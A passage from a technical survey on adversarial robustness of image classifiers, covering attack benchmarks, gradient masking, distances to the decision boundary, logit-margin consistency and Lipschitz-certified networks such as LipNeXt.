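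Since nobody knows the true distances, benchmarks compare each attack with the best result that any attack has found. Cinà, Rony and colleagues (2024), in *AttackBench*, ran 102 implementations of 20 attacks, with at most 2,000 passes through the network per image. For fixed-radius attacks they searched for the smallest radius at which the attack still worked. They then took the smallest distance found for each image as the reference and scored every attack by

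$$\frac{\rho\,\varepsilon_0 - A}{\rho\,\varepsilon_0 - A^*}$$

Here $\rho$ is the accuracy on unmodified images, $\varepsilon_0$ is the largest reference distance, and $A$ and $A^*$ are the areas under the curves of robust accuracy against radius for the attack and the reference, respectively. Each area equals the average distance, counting misclassified images as zero and distances above $\varepsilon_0$ as $\varepsilon_0$.

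On CIFAR-10 in the $\ell_2$ norm, DDN tied for first at 92.9% with APGD, an improved version of the fixed-radius attack PGD. DeepFool was among the worst, with 40.6% in one software library and 32.3% in another. This is partly because it is designed to be fast and uses only a fraction of the allowed passes, but published distances that rely on DeepFool alone are probably too large.

An attack can also get a high score while substantially overstating the distance. Suppose a network classifies every image correctly, the largest reference distance is 1 and the average is 0.20. An attack that finds an average distance of 0.28 overstates the average by 40% but still scores $0.72/0.80 = 90\%$.

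An attack's score depends as much on the software implementation as on the algorithm. On ImageNet in $\ell_2$, APGD scored 95.9% in one library and 36.2% in its original code. The two versions use different loss functions by default.

Scionis and colleagues built the latest benchmark, which combines attacks instead of ranking them. They used a program to divide a fixed number of passes among seven minimum-norm methods, choosing the division on 17 networks and testing it on 13 others. With 12,000 passes per image, the combinations matched or beat AutoAttack on all 13 networks in $\ell_1$, 12 in $\ell_2$ and 10 in $\ell_\infty$. On a scale similar to AttackBench's, they scored from 98.4% to nearly 100% in $\ell_2$, against 93.7% to nearly 100% for AutoAttack. In $\ell_\infty$, there was little room for improvement because AutoAttack always scored at least 98.2%. The final $\ell_2$ combination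 left out DDN, which was available, presumably because the other methods covered the same images.

AutoAttack was at a slight disadvantage because Scionis and colleagues had to reconstruct its curve from ten radii per network. A more basic limit of both benchmarks is that the reference is the best result from a pool of attacks, so if all of them miss a nearby boundary point, every score is too high.

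### When the gradient vanishes

All the attacks described so far follow gradients, so they can't make progress where the score is flat. The tanh example in the previous section had this problem, and so did the early attacks on malicious-PDF detectors. Researchers call it gradient masking when adversarial examples exist near an input but the gradients there don't lead to them. The attack then fails or finds a more distant adversarial example, so the reported distance is too large.

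Masking can arise from the loss function alone. With two classes, the gradient of the cross-entropy loss is the negative gradient of the logit margin times the probability of the wrong class. At a logit margin of 12, that probability is about $6 \times 10^{-6}$, which is small but usable. Multiplying the logits by ten raises the margin to 120 and lowers the probability to about $10^{-52}$. Standard 32-bit arithmetic can't represent a positive number that small, so the computed gradient is exactly zero. The boundary hasn't moved, but an attack that follows the gradient of this loss no longer has a direction to move in.

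Burfitt, Brodzki and Dłotko (2026), in *Understanding the Geometry of Deep Learning with Decision Boundary Volume*, trained ordinary networks well past the point of lowest test loss. Many gradients away from the boundary then came out as zero, and the fast gradient sign method became much less effective.

One remedy is to compute the attack's loss directly from the logits, as Carlini and Wagner do, or to use the ratio of logit gaps that Croce and Hein introduced, which doesn't change when the logits are rescaled. Another is to use only the gradient's direction. Cinà and colleagues found that nearly all the top-ranked attacks do this in some form. Random restarts help the search leave a flat region, and one of AutoAttack's four attacks uses no gradients.

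Removing the limit on the size of the change also gives a simple test for a broken attack. With no limit, an attacker could replace the image with a picture of something else, so a working attack should succeed every time. In AttackBench, the two versions of DeepFool succeeded on 98.6% and 84.9% of CIFAR-10 images in $\ell_2$. But an attack can pass this test and still perform poorly. One version of PGD succeeded on every image in $\ell_1$ but scored only 55.6%, because its changes were far larger than necessary.

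Comparing two methods is a better check. Ngnawé and colleagues used FAB to estimate $\ell_\infty$ distances for all 10,000 test images on a range of robustly trained networks. They compared the robust accuracy from AutoAttack at a radius of 8/255 with the share of images that were correctly classified and had an estimated distance above that radius. The mean absolute difference was 1.3 percentage points on CIFAR-10 and 0.48 on CIFAR-100, a similar collection with 100 classes.

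This is good evidence that FAB's distances are about right near 8/255 for networks of this type. It doesn't test the distances of individual images, or distances far from 8/255. The two methods are also not fully independent, since AutoAttack includes FAB, and masking that made both fail would go unnoticed.

### How small are the distances?

Distances to the decision boundary are very small in ordinary networks. In *The geometry of neural network decision boundaries*, Paiton, Schultheiss and colleagues (2026) measured $\ell_2$ distances for 100 correctly classified CIFAR-10 test images, ten from each class. They compared two ResNet-50 networks, one trained normally and one trained adversarially at an $\ell_2$ radius of 0.5.

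They also went beyond the nearest boundary point. After finding the shortest change that altered the prediction, they looked for the shortest one at right angles to it, then the shortest at right angles to both, and continued until they had 50 directions per image. They report the results as accuracies at several radii. Dividing these by the accuracy on unmodified images turns them into numbers of images out of 100:

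| Images with a distance above | Ordinary, nearest direction | Ordinary, 10th direction | Adversarially trained, nearest direction | Adversarially trained, 10th direction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 54 | 88 | 95 | 100 |
| 0.25 | 2 | 11 | 88 | 100 |
| 0.5 | 0 | 0 | 72 | 96 |
| 1 | 0 | 0 | 40 | 81 |
| 2 | 0 | 0 | 3 | 19 |

In the ordinary network, 46 of the 100 images are within 0.1 of the boundary and 98 are within 0.25. A change of length 0.1 is equivalent to changing about 650 of the 3,072 colour values by one brightness level out of 255. For the adversarially trained network, the median distance is between 0.5 and 1, several times larger. Adversarial training also lowered accuracy on unmodified images, from 95.3% to 90.8%. The sample is small, but sampling error can't explain such a large difference between the networks. The distances are upper bounds, so a better attack could only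 lower them.

The distances depend heavily on the dataset. MNIST images are mostly pure black or white, and the classes are further apart than in CIFAR-10. At a radius of 2, the ordinary CIFAR-10 network had no accuracy left even in the tenth direction. At the same radius, an ordinary MNIST network still had 1.8% accuracy in the nearest direction, and an adversarially trained one had 69%.

The CIFAR-10 training images are far enough apart to allow a larger margin than networks have, at least in the $\ell_\infty$ norm. Burfitt and colleagues give 0.22 as the smallest $\ell_\infty$ distance between training images of different classes. A classifier that assigns every input the class of its nearest training image would therefore have an $\ell_\infty$ margin of at least 0.11, or 28 brightness levels, on every training image. The usual test radius is 8 levels. Such a classifier would do badly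 on new images, so this doesn't show that large margins and high accuracy can go together.

### How many directions lead to the boundary?

In the ordinary network, the boundary lies within 0.25 along even the tenth direction for 89 of the 100 images. Paiton and colleagues also tried 100 random mixtures of the directions they had found, and the boundary was usually close there too. The distance grew smoothly as they added directions, fastest over the first few. They conclude that the boundary is close throughout a large connected set of directions, which contradicts the old idea that adversarial examples sit in small isolated pockets.

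I would put one qualification on this result — they counted only boundary points with valid pixel values.

These made up as little as 40% of the mixtures for the ordinary network and 60% for the adversarially trained one. Leaving out the rest probably makes the boundary look closer than it is in a typical mixture.

The boundary must also bend, because Paiton and colleagues found 50 directions at right angles to each other that reach it for every CIFAR-10 image. If the ten scores were linear, there would be only nine flat boundaries around an image, one per rival class. Ignoring the limits on pixel values, nine directions at right angles would use up all nine boundaries, and a tenth would never reach one.

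They measured the bending as well. At a boundary point between classes $i$ and $j$, let $F = f_i - f_j$, where $i$ is the correct class, and let $v$ be a direction of length 1 along the boundary. The curvature in that direction is

$$\kappa(v) = -\frac{v^\top \nabla^2 F\, v}{\|\nabla F\|_2}$$

where $\nabla^2 F$ is the table of second derivatives. Zero means flat, and a positive value means that the boundary bends toward the image. Multiplying the logits by ten changes the top and bottom equally, so curvature, like distance, doesn't depend on the scale of the scores. ReLU networks have no useful second derivatives, so Paiton and colleagues switched to a smooth type of unit for this part, and used 50 images with ten directions each.

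Every boundary point had some directions of positive and some of negative curvature. The boundary curved much more in the directions the attack had found than in random ones. Adversarial training made the boundary flatter and more distant, and the training method affected both properties far more than the architecture did.

### How the distance changes during training

Mickisch, Assion and colleagues (2020) found in *Understanding the Decision Boundary of Deep Neural Networks* that the boundary moves closer to the data as a network learns. They trained a small convolutional network on Fashion-MNIST, a set of greyscale pictures of clothes, and ran DeepFool on 1,000 training and 1,000 test images after each of 40 passes through the training data.

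Before training, the boundary was very close to the images. The average distance jumped to its peak after the first training pass. It then fell, quickly at first and more slowly later, and kept falling even when the error rates had almost stopped changing. Training and test images had about the same distances throughout. The pattern was the same in $\ell_2$ and $\ell_\infty$, and a different network on MNIST showed a smaller decline. The paper mentions CIFAR-10 but leaves those results for a later version.

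DeepFool gives only upper bounds, so a falling estimate doesn't prove that the true distance fell. The attack might have overstated the distances more in the early networks than in the late ones. That seems unlikely, because longer training tends to produce flatter scores and weaker gradients, which would raise the later estimates.

Mickisch and colleagues doubted that overfitting explains the falling distance, because the distance was already falling while the test error was still improving. They also doubted that the network was too small to combine high accuracy with large distances, because the same architecture kept its distances fairly high when they replaced half of each training batch with PGD adversarial examples. On MNIST, the average $\ell_2$ distance was then nearly twice as large as after ordinary training, and both networks had close to the lowest possible error.

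Mickisch and colleagues suggest that the distance shrinks because of how training corrects misclassified images, which were much closer to the boundary than the others. Cross-entropy penalizes mistakes heavily, so training moves the boundary toward these images until it passes them. The images are then classified correctly but lie right beside the boundary. Mickisch and colleagues acknowledge that this can't be the full explanation, because the boundary also moved closer to images that had been classified correctly all along.

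### Measuring the amount of boundary

The input margin describes only the nearest boundary point. Burfitt and colleagues instead measure how much boundary a region contains. They call this quantity the decision boundary volume, and it is the equivalent of surface area in a space of thousands of dimensions.

The points within a small distance $\varepsilon$ of a surface with area $A$ fill a volume of about $2\varepsilon A$, so the share of random points in a region that lie within $\varepsilon$ of the boundary is proportional to the boundary's area there. Burfitt and colleagues relied on this. They picked 100,000 points in small boxes around the training images and used the fast gradient sign method to test whether each was within about 0.003 of the boundary. This test misses some points that are within that distance, so the volumes are underestimates.

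In convolutional networks trained with different rates of dropout, a technique that switches off random units during training, the volume around the training images was lowest at or slightly before the rate with the best test accuracy. Fully connected networks showed no consistent pattern. The volume also can't substitute for the input margin, because a network could have very little boundary near the data and still have all of it right next to the images. The random points used to measure the volume are noisy versions of the images, and they don't favor the worst-case direction.

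### Text has no obvious ruler

For text, researchers can measure distance by counting edits, such as inserted, deleted or replaced words. Biggio and colleagues did this when they counted the keywords added to each malicious PDF file. An edit count is easy to interpret, but it treats all edits alike, even though a single edit that replaces "good" with "bad" in a film review changes the correct answer. Researchers can also measure distance between embeddings, the lists of numbers that a network uses to represent words. Gradient attacks work on embeddings as they do on pixels, but the nearest boundary point may not correspond to any actual text.

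## Can the logit margin show which inputs are closest to the boundary?

Within one adversarially trained network, the images with the smallest logit margins tend to be the ones closest to the decision boundary. The logit margin takes much less computation than the distance to the boundary, so it can help find these images. It can't be used to compare distances between networks, because images are further from the boundary in adversarially trained networks than in ordinary ones, but usually have smaller logit margins.

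### More robust networks usually have smaller logit margins

Seguin, Ndirango and colleagues (2021), in *Understanding the Logit Distributions of Adversarially-Trained Deep Neural Networks*, trained the same architecture on CIFAR-10 with and without adversarial examples. The ordinary network classified 94.5% of test images correctly, but none under attack. The adversarially trained network classified 74.0% correctly, and 41.5% under attack. Its logit margins were much smaller. Their distribution peaked at zero, and few exceeded 5. Grabinski, Gavrikov and colleagues (2022), in *Robust Models are less Over-Confident*, found that adversarially trained networks are less overconfident even on unmodified images, although a network's confidence also depends on its activation functions and pooling.

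The distance to the boundary can grow while the logit margin shrinks because the margin also falls more slowly as the image changes. *Label Smoothing and Logit Squeezing* (Shafahi, Ghiasi and colleagues, 2019) examined both parts of the first-order distance estimate, which divides the logit margin by the size of its gradient. On MNIST, adversarial training reduced both, but it reduced the gradient far more, so the estimated distance increased. For an adversarially trained CIFAR-10 network, the estimate put 55.0% of images more than 8/255 from the boundary, and 55.6% survived an actual attack of that size. The estimate was much less accurate on MNIST at a radius of 0.3, where it predicted that 57% of images would survive and about 95% did.

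Cross-entropy, the usual training loss, helps explain the smaller margins. Suppose a two-class network gives the right class a lead of $m$ on a share $a$ of its training images, and gives the wrong class the same lead on the rest. The average loss is lowest at

$$m = \ln\frac{a}{1-a}$$

If the network classifies 99% of the images correctly, the logit margin that minimizes the loss is 4.6. If it classifies only 60% correctly, which is more typical when it trains on attacked images, the best margin is 0.41, because the loss heavily penalizes confident mistakes.

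By this reasoning, the scores should grow once the network has learned the attacked training images too. Seguin and colleagues saw this late in training, when the top logits on training images became large and the network stayed robust. They still describe small logit margins as a requirement for robustness overall. That can't be strictly true, because multiplying all the logits by ten would make the margins ten times larger without moving the boundary.

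Adversarially trained networks also differ a lot from one another. Ngnawé and colleagues measured the logit margin below which 95% of the images with input margins of at most 8/255 fall. It was 1.20 for one CIFAR-10 network and 11.04 for another with the same architecture. A logit margin of 5 would therefore suggest a safe image in the first network and a vulnerable one in the second. The second network was less robust, with a robust accuracy of 36.9% against 51.1% for the first.

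Dividing out the scale is one way to make networks comparable. In *Margin-Drop Coordinates for Cross-Budget Robustness Evaluation*, Huang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) divide the logit margin by $\varepsilon\|\nabla\phi(x)\|_q$, the largest drop that the gradient predicts within radius $\varepsilon$. The result is the first-order distance estimate in units of $\varepsilon$. They compared four robust networks with ordinary networks of the same architecture, at an $\ell_2$ radius of 0.25. For the median image, the ratio was higher in the robust network by 4.27 to 39.18, so the estimated distance was about 1.1 to 9.8 greater.

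Normalizing corrects the direction of the comparison, but the result is still a first-order estimate. Across 42 pretrained networks, the median ratio had essentially no correlation (−0.02) with how many more images failed when Huang and colleagues lengthened their attack from 10 steps to 200.

### Margin consistency

All images in a single network share one scale, so the order of their logit margins at least has a fixed meaning. Ngnawé and colleagues call a network margin-consistent if this order is the same as the order of the input margins, so that for every pair of inputs

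$$d(x_1) \le d(x_2) \iff \phi(x_1) \le \phi(x_2)$$

$\phi$ is the predicted class's logit minus the next largest logit, and $d$ is the distance to the nearest point where the prediction changes. The definition therefore also covers misclassified images. An image can be far from the boundary but on the wrong side of it, and a large logit margin doesn't mean the prediction is right.

An image is non-robust at radius $\varepsilon$ if its input margin is at most $\varepsilon$. Ngnawé and colleagues prove that such images can be detected perfectly if and only if the network is margin-consistent. Perfect detection means that for every radius and every finite set of images, there is a cut-off $\lambda$ such that the images with $\phi(x) \le \lambda$ are exactly the non-robust ones.

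The cut-off $\lambda$ is the logit margin of the non-robust image with the largest input margin. The other non-robust images are no further from the boundary, so their logit margins are no larger than $\lambda$. The robust images are all further away, so their logit margins are above $\lambda$.

For the converse, suppose the logit margin ranks two images in the wrong order. Image A has a logit margin of 2 and an input margin of 10/255, while image B has a logit margin of 3 and an input margin of 5/255. At a radius of 8/255, only B is non-robust. A logit-margin cut-off must be at least 3 to flag B, so it also flags A, which is robust.

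The theorem nearly restates the definition. It doesn't show whether any real network is margin-consistent, or what happens when the two orders agree only roughly. It also gives no way to find $\lambda$ without first measuring some input margins.

### How well do trained networks rank images?

Ngnawé and colleagues tested 32 adversarially trained networks, 19 on CIFAR-10 and 13 on CIFAR-100. Most came from RobustBench, a public collection of defended networks. For each network, they compared the logit margins of the 10,000 test images with the images' $\ell_\infty$ distances to the boundary, as estimated by FAB.

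They measured the agreement with Kendall's $\tau$, the share of image pairs that both margins put in the same order minus the share they put in opposite orders. A value of 1 means perfect margin consistency and 0 means no relation. Without ties, the share of pairs in the same order is $(1+\tau)/2$, so a $\tau$ of 0.75 means the logit margin orders 87.5% of pairs correctly.

Thirty of the 32 networks had correlations between 0.68 and 0.85. Smaller tests gave similar correlations of 0.66 to 0.80 for ten CIFAR-10 networks in the $\ell_2$ norm and 0.63 to 0.78 for five ImageNet networks. These correlations would be too high if FAB overstated the distance more for images with large logit margins. However, FAB's agreement with AutoAttack makes a large error near 8/255 unlikely.

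Ngnawé and colleagues then used the logit margin to detect images that are non-robust at 8/255. One of their scores, the AUROC, is the probability that a randomly chosen non-robust image has a smaller logit margin than a randomly chosen robust one. For the same 30 networks, it was between 93% and 98%. This is higher than the share of correctly ordered pairs because the AUROC excludes pairs on the same side of 8/255, including those that are hard to order because both images are about equally far from the boundary.

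The false-alarm rate is more relevant to someone who wants to use the detector. If the cut-off is high enough to catch 95% of the non-robust images, the detector also flags between 12% and 33% of the robust ones. With 5,000 images of each kind, it would miss 250 non-robust images and raise about 620 to 1,640 false alarms. That is accurate enough to choose which images to test with a proper attack or a formal proof, but not to replace either.

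The ranking also reduces the number of images that must be attacked to estimate robust accuracy. Ngnawé and colleagues attacked 500 random images, chose the logit margin cut-off that worked best on them, and counted how many of the full 10,000 images were correctly classified with margins above that cut-off. For most networks, attacking even 300 images gave an average error below 2 percentage points.

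*Margin-Consistent Deep Subtyping of Invasive Lung Adenocarcinoma via Perturbation Fidelity* (Sabouri Rad, Huang and colleagues, 2026) has since applied the idea to microscope slides of lung tumours. It reports Kendall values of 0.88 in training and 0.64 in validation, but these values measure agreement between the network's last-layer features and its logits, so they are not evidence that logit margins rank slides by their distance to the boundary in input space.

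### The two exceptions

The logit margin was a poor indicator of which inputs were closest to the boundary in two CIFAR-10 networks, one trained with MMA (Ding et al.) and the other with DyART (Xu et al.). This may be surprising, because both methods directly enlarge input margins.

| Network and score | Kendall's $\tau$ | AUROC | Robust images flagged when catching 95% of non-robust ones |
|---|---|---|---|
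| 30 other networks, logit margin | 0.68 to 0.85 | 93% to 98% | 12% to 33% |
| MMA, logit margin | 0.28 | 67% | 83% |
| MMA, learned pseudo-margin | 0.57 | 88% | 51% |
| DyART, logit margin | 0.43 | 83% | 83% |
| DyART, learned pseudo-margin | 0.62 | 94% | 33% |

Ngnawé and colleagues don't explain the exceptions, but their results rule out some explanations. Low robustness isn't the cause, because the DyART network had the third-highest robust accuracy of the 19, at 63.9%. Unequal distances between the last layer's weight vectors aren't the main cause either, because replacing the logit margin with the exact distance to the boundary in the last layer's feature space raised the correlations only to 0.32 and 0.45.

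Enlarging input margins doesn't always destroy the ranking either. An $\ell_2$ network that appears to be another MMA model reached 0.66, though this was the lowest value of the ten $\ell_2$ networks. These methods may change the distance to the boundary while leaving the scores at the image less constrained, but this is only a guess. Testing it would require training otherwise identical networks with and without the margin objective.

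The features of both networks do contain information about the distance. Ngnawé and colleagues trained a small network to predict FAB distances from these features, using 5,000 training images, with 1,000 of them held back for validation. Its output, which they call a pseudo-margin, ranked test images by distance much better than the logit margin did. But both values of $\tau$ remained below those of the other 30 networks, and the method requires attacking thousands of images first.

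### Why would the two orders agree?

If the logit margin fell towards the boundary at the same average rate for every image, it would be proportional to the distance to the boundary. It can still rank images correctly by distance if the rates differ somewhat. For example, if two images have logit margins of 2 and 3, the first is closer to the boundary as long as the second image's margin falls less than 1.5 times as fast on average as the first's.

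Ngnawé and colleagues hypothesize that the rates might be similar because the part of the network before the last layer is locally an isometry, meaning it preserves distances up to a constant factor, at least in directions perpendicular to the boundary. The boundary point closest to an image would then map to the boundary point closest to the image's features. Since the last layer is linear, the distance in feature space is proportional to the logit margin if the weight vectors are equally far apart.

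To check this, they measured the feature-space distance between an image and its nearest adversarial example. This feature distance correlated with both the input margin and the logit margin. Both correlations follow from the hypothesis, but they are a weak test of it, because an isometry requires a constant ratio between feature distance and input distance, and a correlation can be strong even when the ratio varies. Also, preserving distances along one path doesn't guarantee that the nearest boundary point in feature space corresponds to any image near the original. The hypothesis is sufficient for margin consistency, but a weaker one could also explain a $\tau$ of 0.75.

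A Lipschitz bound does not guarantee that images with smaller logit margins are closer to the boundary. It limits how fast the logit margin can fall, so that $\phi(x) \le L\,d(x)$ for some constant $L$, but the margin can still fall more slowly for some images than for others. With $L = 10$, one image could have an input margin of 1 and a logit margin of 8, and another an input margin of 2 and a logit margin of 4. Both satisfy the bound, but the image closer to the boundary has the larger logit margin.

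If variation in the slope is what spoils the ranking, measuring the slope should help. Jung and Szyller (2026), in *Auditing Adversarial Robustness with Training-time Canaries*, select fragile training images by the score

$$\phi(x) - \varepsilon\,\|\nabla\phi(x)\|_1$$

which estimates how much of the logit margin would remain after the worst $\ell_\infty$ change of size $\varepsilon$. If all gradients were the same size, this would give the same order as the logit margin alone. They gave the selected images the label of the runner-up class, retrained the network, and tested whether an attack could restore the original label. At 8/255 it succeeded on 91% of the images whose new labels the network had learned, while an ordinary attack on correctly classified images succeeded on 37%. The gap can't be credited to the score alone, because the relabelling also puts these images in a region where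 most similar images have the original label.

### Where the ranking may fail

The evidence for margin consistency comes from adversarially trained networks. Ngnawé and colleagues excluded ordinary networks, reasoning that nearly all their images are vulnerable at the usual radii, which leaves little to detect. Rankings also don't transfer between the two kinds of network. Seguin and colleagues ranked the images of each class by confidence and found that 11.8% of images moved by more than half the length of the ranking between an ordinary and an adversarially trained network, compared with about 1.1% between two adversarially trained networks.

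Very long training might also weaken the relation. Networks trained long after they reach zero training error tend towards neural collapse, a state in which all images of a class have nearly the same features. Ngnawé and colleagues warn that differences between logit margins could then stop reflecting differences in distance, but they didn't test this.

Inputs constructed by an attacker are a more immediate problem. The adversarial examples that FAB found had very small logit margins, so the detector would flag them. But FAB looks for points right at the boundary, and an attacker can go further past it. In *When Does Perturbation Consistency Add Information Beyond Softmax Confidence?*, Kalita and Singh (2026) tried to use the largest softmax probability to separate clean images from images attacked with PGD at a radius of 2/255. The AUROC was 0.37, worse than guessing, because the attacked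 images usually had higher confidence. When such an attack changes the prediction, the original image is within 2/255 of the attacked image and on the other side of the boundary. The attacked image therefore has an input margin of at most 2/255, however confident the network is.

Even on ordinary test images, a high rank is not a guarantee. Kalita and Singh use the logit margin to guarantee a weaker property, that a prediction stays the same under six mild changes, such as small rotations, blur and JPEG compression. They apply these changes to a set of calibration images and record how far the logits move. A prediction can flip only if its logit margin is at most $\sqrt{2}$ times the length of that movement. They set a cut-off so that, for example, at most 5% of new images both pass it and flip under one of the six changes. This limit held in all 84 runs. The guarantee applies on average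 to images from the same source as the calibration set, and it doesn't cover changes that an attacker chooses.

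## When does a large logit margin guarantee a large distance?

A logit margin guarantees a distance to the decision boundary only when we know a limit on how fast the margin can fall as the input changes. A Lipschitz constant is such a limit, and it holds for every input and every direction. Dividing the logit margin by this constant gives a certified radius, which is a proven lower bound on the distance, and takes only a single pass through the network.

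### The certificate

Let $f$ be the function that turns an image into its list of logits, and suppose it has Lipschitz constant $L$ in the $\ell_2$ norm. A change $\delta$ to the image then moves the list of logits by at most $L\|\delta\|_2$, and it follows that

$$d(x) \ge \frac{\phi(x)}{\sqrt{2}\,L}$$

To prove this, let $x+\delta$ be a boundary point, where the predicted class $y$ ties with some rival $j$. Between $x$ and $x+\delta$, the score of $y$ falls by some amount $a$ and the score of $j$ rises by some amount $b$ (either may be negative). Together they close a gap of at least $\phi(x)$, so the list of logits moves by at least

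$$\sqrt{a^2+b^2} \;\ge\; \frac{a+b}{\sqrt{2}} \;\ge\; \frac{\phi(x)}{\sqrt{2}}$$

If the logit vector has Lipschitz constant $L$ in the $\ell_2$ norm, a perturbation $\delta$ moves it by at most $L\|\delta\|_2$. Any $\delta$ that closes the logit margin $\phi(x)$ therefore satisfies $\|\delta\|_2 \ge \phi(x)/(\sqrt{2}L)$. The $\sqrt{2}$ appears because the smallest logit change that closes the gap moves both scores halfway. If the logit change is measured in the $\ell_\infty$ norm, the factor is 2, since both scores can move by the full amount at once.

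The certificate holds against every attack, including future ones, but it guarantees only that the prediction stays the same. As Brau and colleagues point out in *Lipschitz Thinking*, a network that is confidently wrong at $x$ stays wrong throughout the certified region.

### When is the certificate exact?

The certified radius is calculated as if the margin fell at the maximum rate all the way to the boundary. If the margin falls more slowly anywhere along the shortest path, the certified radius is smaller than the true distance.

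For the toy classifier with scores $2x_1+3x_2-1$ and $-x_1-x_2+1$, $L$ is about 3.86, so the certificate's bound on how fast the margin can fall is 5.46 per unit of distance, while the actual maximum is 5. At $(0.6, 0.8)$, where the logit margin is 3, the certified radius is 0.549 and the true distance is 0.6.

Fazlyab, Entesari and colleagues (2023), in *Certified Robustness via Dynamic Margin Maximization and Improved Lipschitz Regularization*, avoid this loss by bounding each pair of classes separately. If $L_{yj}$ is the Lipschitz constant of the lead $f_y - f_j$, then

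$$d(x) \ge \min_{j\neq y}\frac{f_y(x)-f_j(x)}{L_{yj}}$$

For a linear classifier, this is the exact distance.

Nonlinear classifiers can also have exact certificates. With two classes, let $F = f_1 - f_2$. If $F$ is smooth and its gradient has length exactly 1 in a region around the boundary, then $|F|$ equals the distance to the boundary at points near it. Classifiers designed to have this property are called signed distance classifiers, because the sign of $F$ gives the class and $|F|$ gives the distance.

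Suppose the boundary is a circle of radius 1 centred at the origin. At a point 1.1 from the centre, the function $F(x) = \|x\|_2 - 1$ equals 0.1, which is the point's exact distance to the boundary. The function $(\|x\|_2^2-1)/4$ has the same boundary, and its slope never exceeds 1 within 2 units of the centre, but its value at that point certifies a distance of only 0.0525. Two classifiers can therefore make identical predictions but certify very different distances.

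### Why the certificate is useless for an ordinary network

Networks built from standard layers have a Lipschitz constant, except those that use attention, the core operation of transformers. Nobody knows its value after ordinary training, but the simplest upper bound is the product of the layers' constants. This bound holds because, as Luo and colleagues show, each layer magnifies a difference in its input by at most its own constant. The constant of a linear layer is its spectral norm, the largest factor by which its weight matrix can stretch a vector, and the constant of a ReLU is 1.

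If six layers each have a spectral norm of 5, the product is $5^6 = 15{,}625$. A logit margin of 10 then certifies a radius of

$$\frac{10}{\sqrt{2}\times 15{,}625} \approx 0.00045$$

The smallest possible change to an ordinary image file alters one colour value by one brightness level, and has length $1/255 \approx 0.0039$. This is almost nine times the certified radius, so the certificate covers no other image that such a file could store.

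One reason is that the product can greatly overstate the true constant. It is calculated as if the direction each layer stretches most were also the direction the next layer stretches most. Huster, Chiang and Chadha (2018), in *Limitations of the Lipschitz constant as a defense against adversarial examples*, illustrate this with the absolute value, which a small network can compute as $\text{ReLU}(x) + \text{ReLU}(-x)$. The true Lipschitz constant is 1, but the product is 2 because it includes contributions from both units, which are never active at the same time. They prove that, with $\ell_\infty$ norms, no ReLU network can compute the absolute value with a product below 2.

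The other reason is that ordinary networks really are steep. Brau and colleagues plotted the logit margin around a CIFAR-10 image for an ordinary ResNet-56. It fell from 10.2 at the image to zero about 0.07 away, an average of about 146 per unit of distance. For a network with a Lipschitz constant of 1, the certified radius was about 0.24, which corresponds to a logit margin of 0.34. The second network's logit margin was 30 times smaller, but its boundary was more than three times as far away.

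### Building a network with a known constant

If every layer has a Lipschitz constant of at most 1, so does the whole network, which is then called 1-Lipschitz. Dividing each weight matrix by its spectral norm gives the matrix a Lipschitz constant of 1, but only differences in the direction it stretches most keep their length. Differences in other directions can shrink. If each of ten layers shrinks a difference to 0.8 of its length, about 0.11 of the original length remains. The network is then much flatter than the bound used in the certificate allows, and its logit margins are small.

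Orthogonal matrices avoid this shrinkage. They satisfy $W^\top W = I$, so

$$\|W(u-v)\|_2^2 = (u-v)^\top W^\top W(u-v) = \|u-v\|_2^2$$

Geometrically, they rotate or reflect their input without changing any distances.

The activation function between the layers must preserve differences too. ReLU is 1-Lipschitz but turns every negative value into zero, so a change from −1 to −2 disappears. A common alternative, MinMax, takes two values and outputs the larger, then the smaller. Another is the absolute value, whose slope is 1 or −1 everywhere except at zero.

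An ordinary training step would not keep the matrix $W$ orthogonal. Brau and colleagues describe three ways to address this. The first adds a penalty on $\|W^\top W - I\|$, which keeps $W$ only approximately orthogonal. The second computes $W$ from unrestricted parameters using a formula that always gives an orthogonal matrix. The third changes the training step so that it moves from one orthogonal matrix to another.

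A 1-Lipschitz network still needs training for a large margin. Certifying a radius of 36/255, or about 0.14, requires a logit margin of 0.2, and certifying a radius of 1 requires 1.41. Without a loss that encourages such margins, the certified radii are correct but close to zero. One common loss subtracts an offset, typically $\sqrt{2}L\varepsilon$, from the true class's logit before computing cross-entropy, so the loss is low only when that logit exceeds the others by more than the offset. Because the Lipschitz constant $L$ is fixed, the network can't achieve this just by scaling up its logits.

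Another method, GloRo, adds an "abstain" class that the network predicts whenever the logit margin is below $\sqrt{2}L\varepsilon$. The network also abstains on attacked images, because an image pushed across the boundary by a change of length at most $\varepsilon$ can't have a logit margin above $\sqrt{2}L\varepsilon$.

Zhang, Zhu and colleagues (2026) tried to use this idea on ordinary networks in *Adversarial Detection for Pre-trained Classifiers via Lipschitz-Margin Analysis with Certification*. They call numerical Lipschitz bounds for these networks "vacuous" and replaced the proven constant with a local estimate. At a radius of 0.5, one of their detectors caught at least 99% of attacks on a CIFAR-10 network but also rejected 93.6% of clean images. Adversarial training reduced these false alarms to 32.2%.

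### LipNeXt

*LipNeXt* (Hu, Hu and Fredrikson, 2026) scaled 1-Lipschitz networks to two billion parameters. Each training step multiplies a weight matrix by the exponential of a matrix $A$ with $A^\top = -A$. The exponential of such a matrix is a rotation, so the weights stay orthogonal. Computing the exponential exactly is slow, but training steps are usually so small that $I + A + \tfrac{1}{2}A^2$ or a slightly longer sum is accurate enough. To stop the errors from accumulating, the method replaces each weight matrix with the nearest orthogonal one after every pass through the training data.

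The network also needs to combine information from different parts of the image. Convolutions normally do this with weighted sums of neighbouring pixels. Hu and colleagues prove that a convolution on a single channel, with edges that wrap around, preserves all distances only if all it does is shift the image and possibly flip its sign. LipNeXt therefore shifts some channels by one position and does the rest of the mixing with orthogonal matrices. Its activation function takes the absolute value of three quarters of the channels and leaves the others unchanged.

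Certified accuracy is the share of test images that the network classifies correctly with a certified radius of at least $\varepsilon$. All radii here are $\ell_2$ distances. A radius of 36/255 covers, for example, a change of one brightness level in each of 1,296 colour values.

| LipNeXt network | Accuracy on unmodified images | Certified at 36/255 | Certified at 72/255 | Certified at 108/255 | Certified at 1 |
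|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, 256 million parameters | 85.0% | 73.2% | 58.8% | 43.3% | – |
| CIFAR-10, 512 million parameters, extra generated images | 92.7% | 81.7% | 68.6% | 55.8% | – |
| ImageNet, 2 billion parameters, trained for 36/255 | 57.0% | 41.2% | – | – | – |
| ImageNet, 2 billion parameters, trained for 1 | 41.0% | – | – | – | 22.4% |

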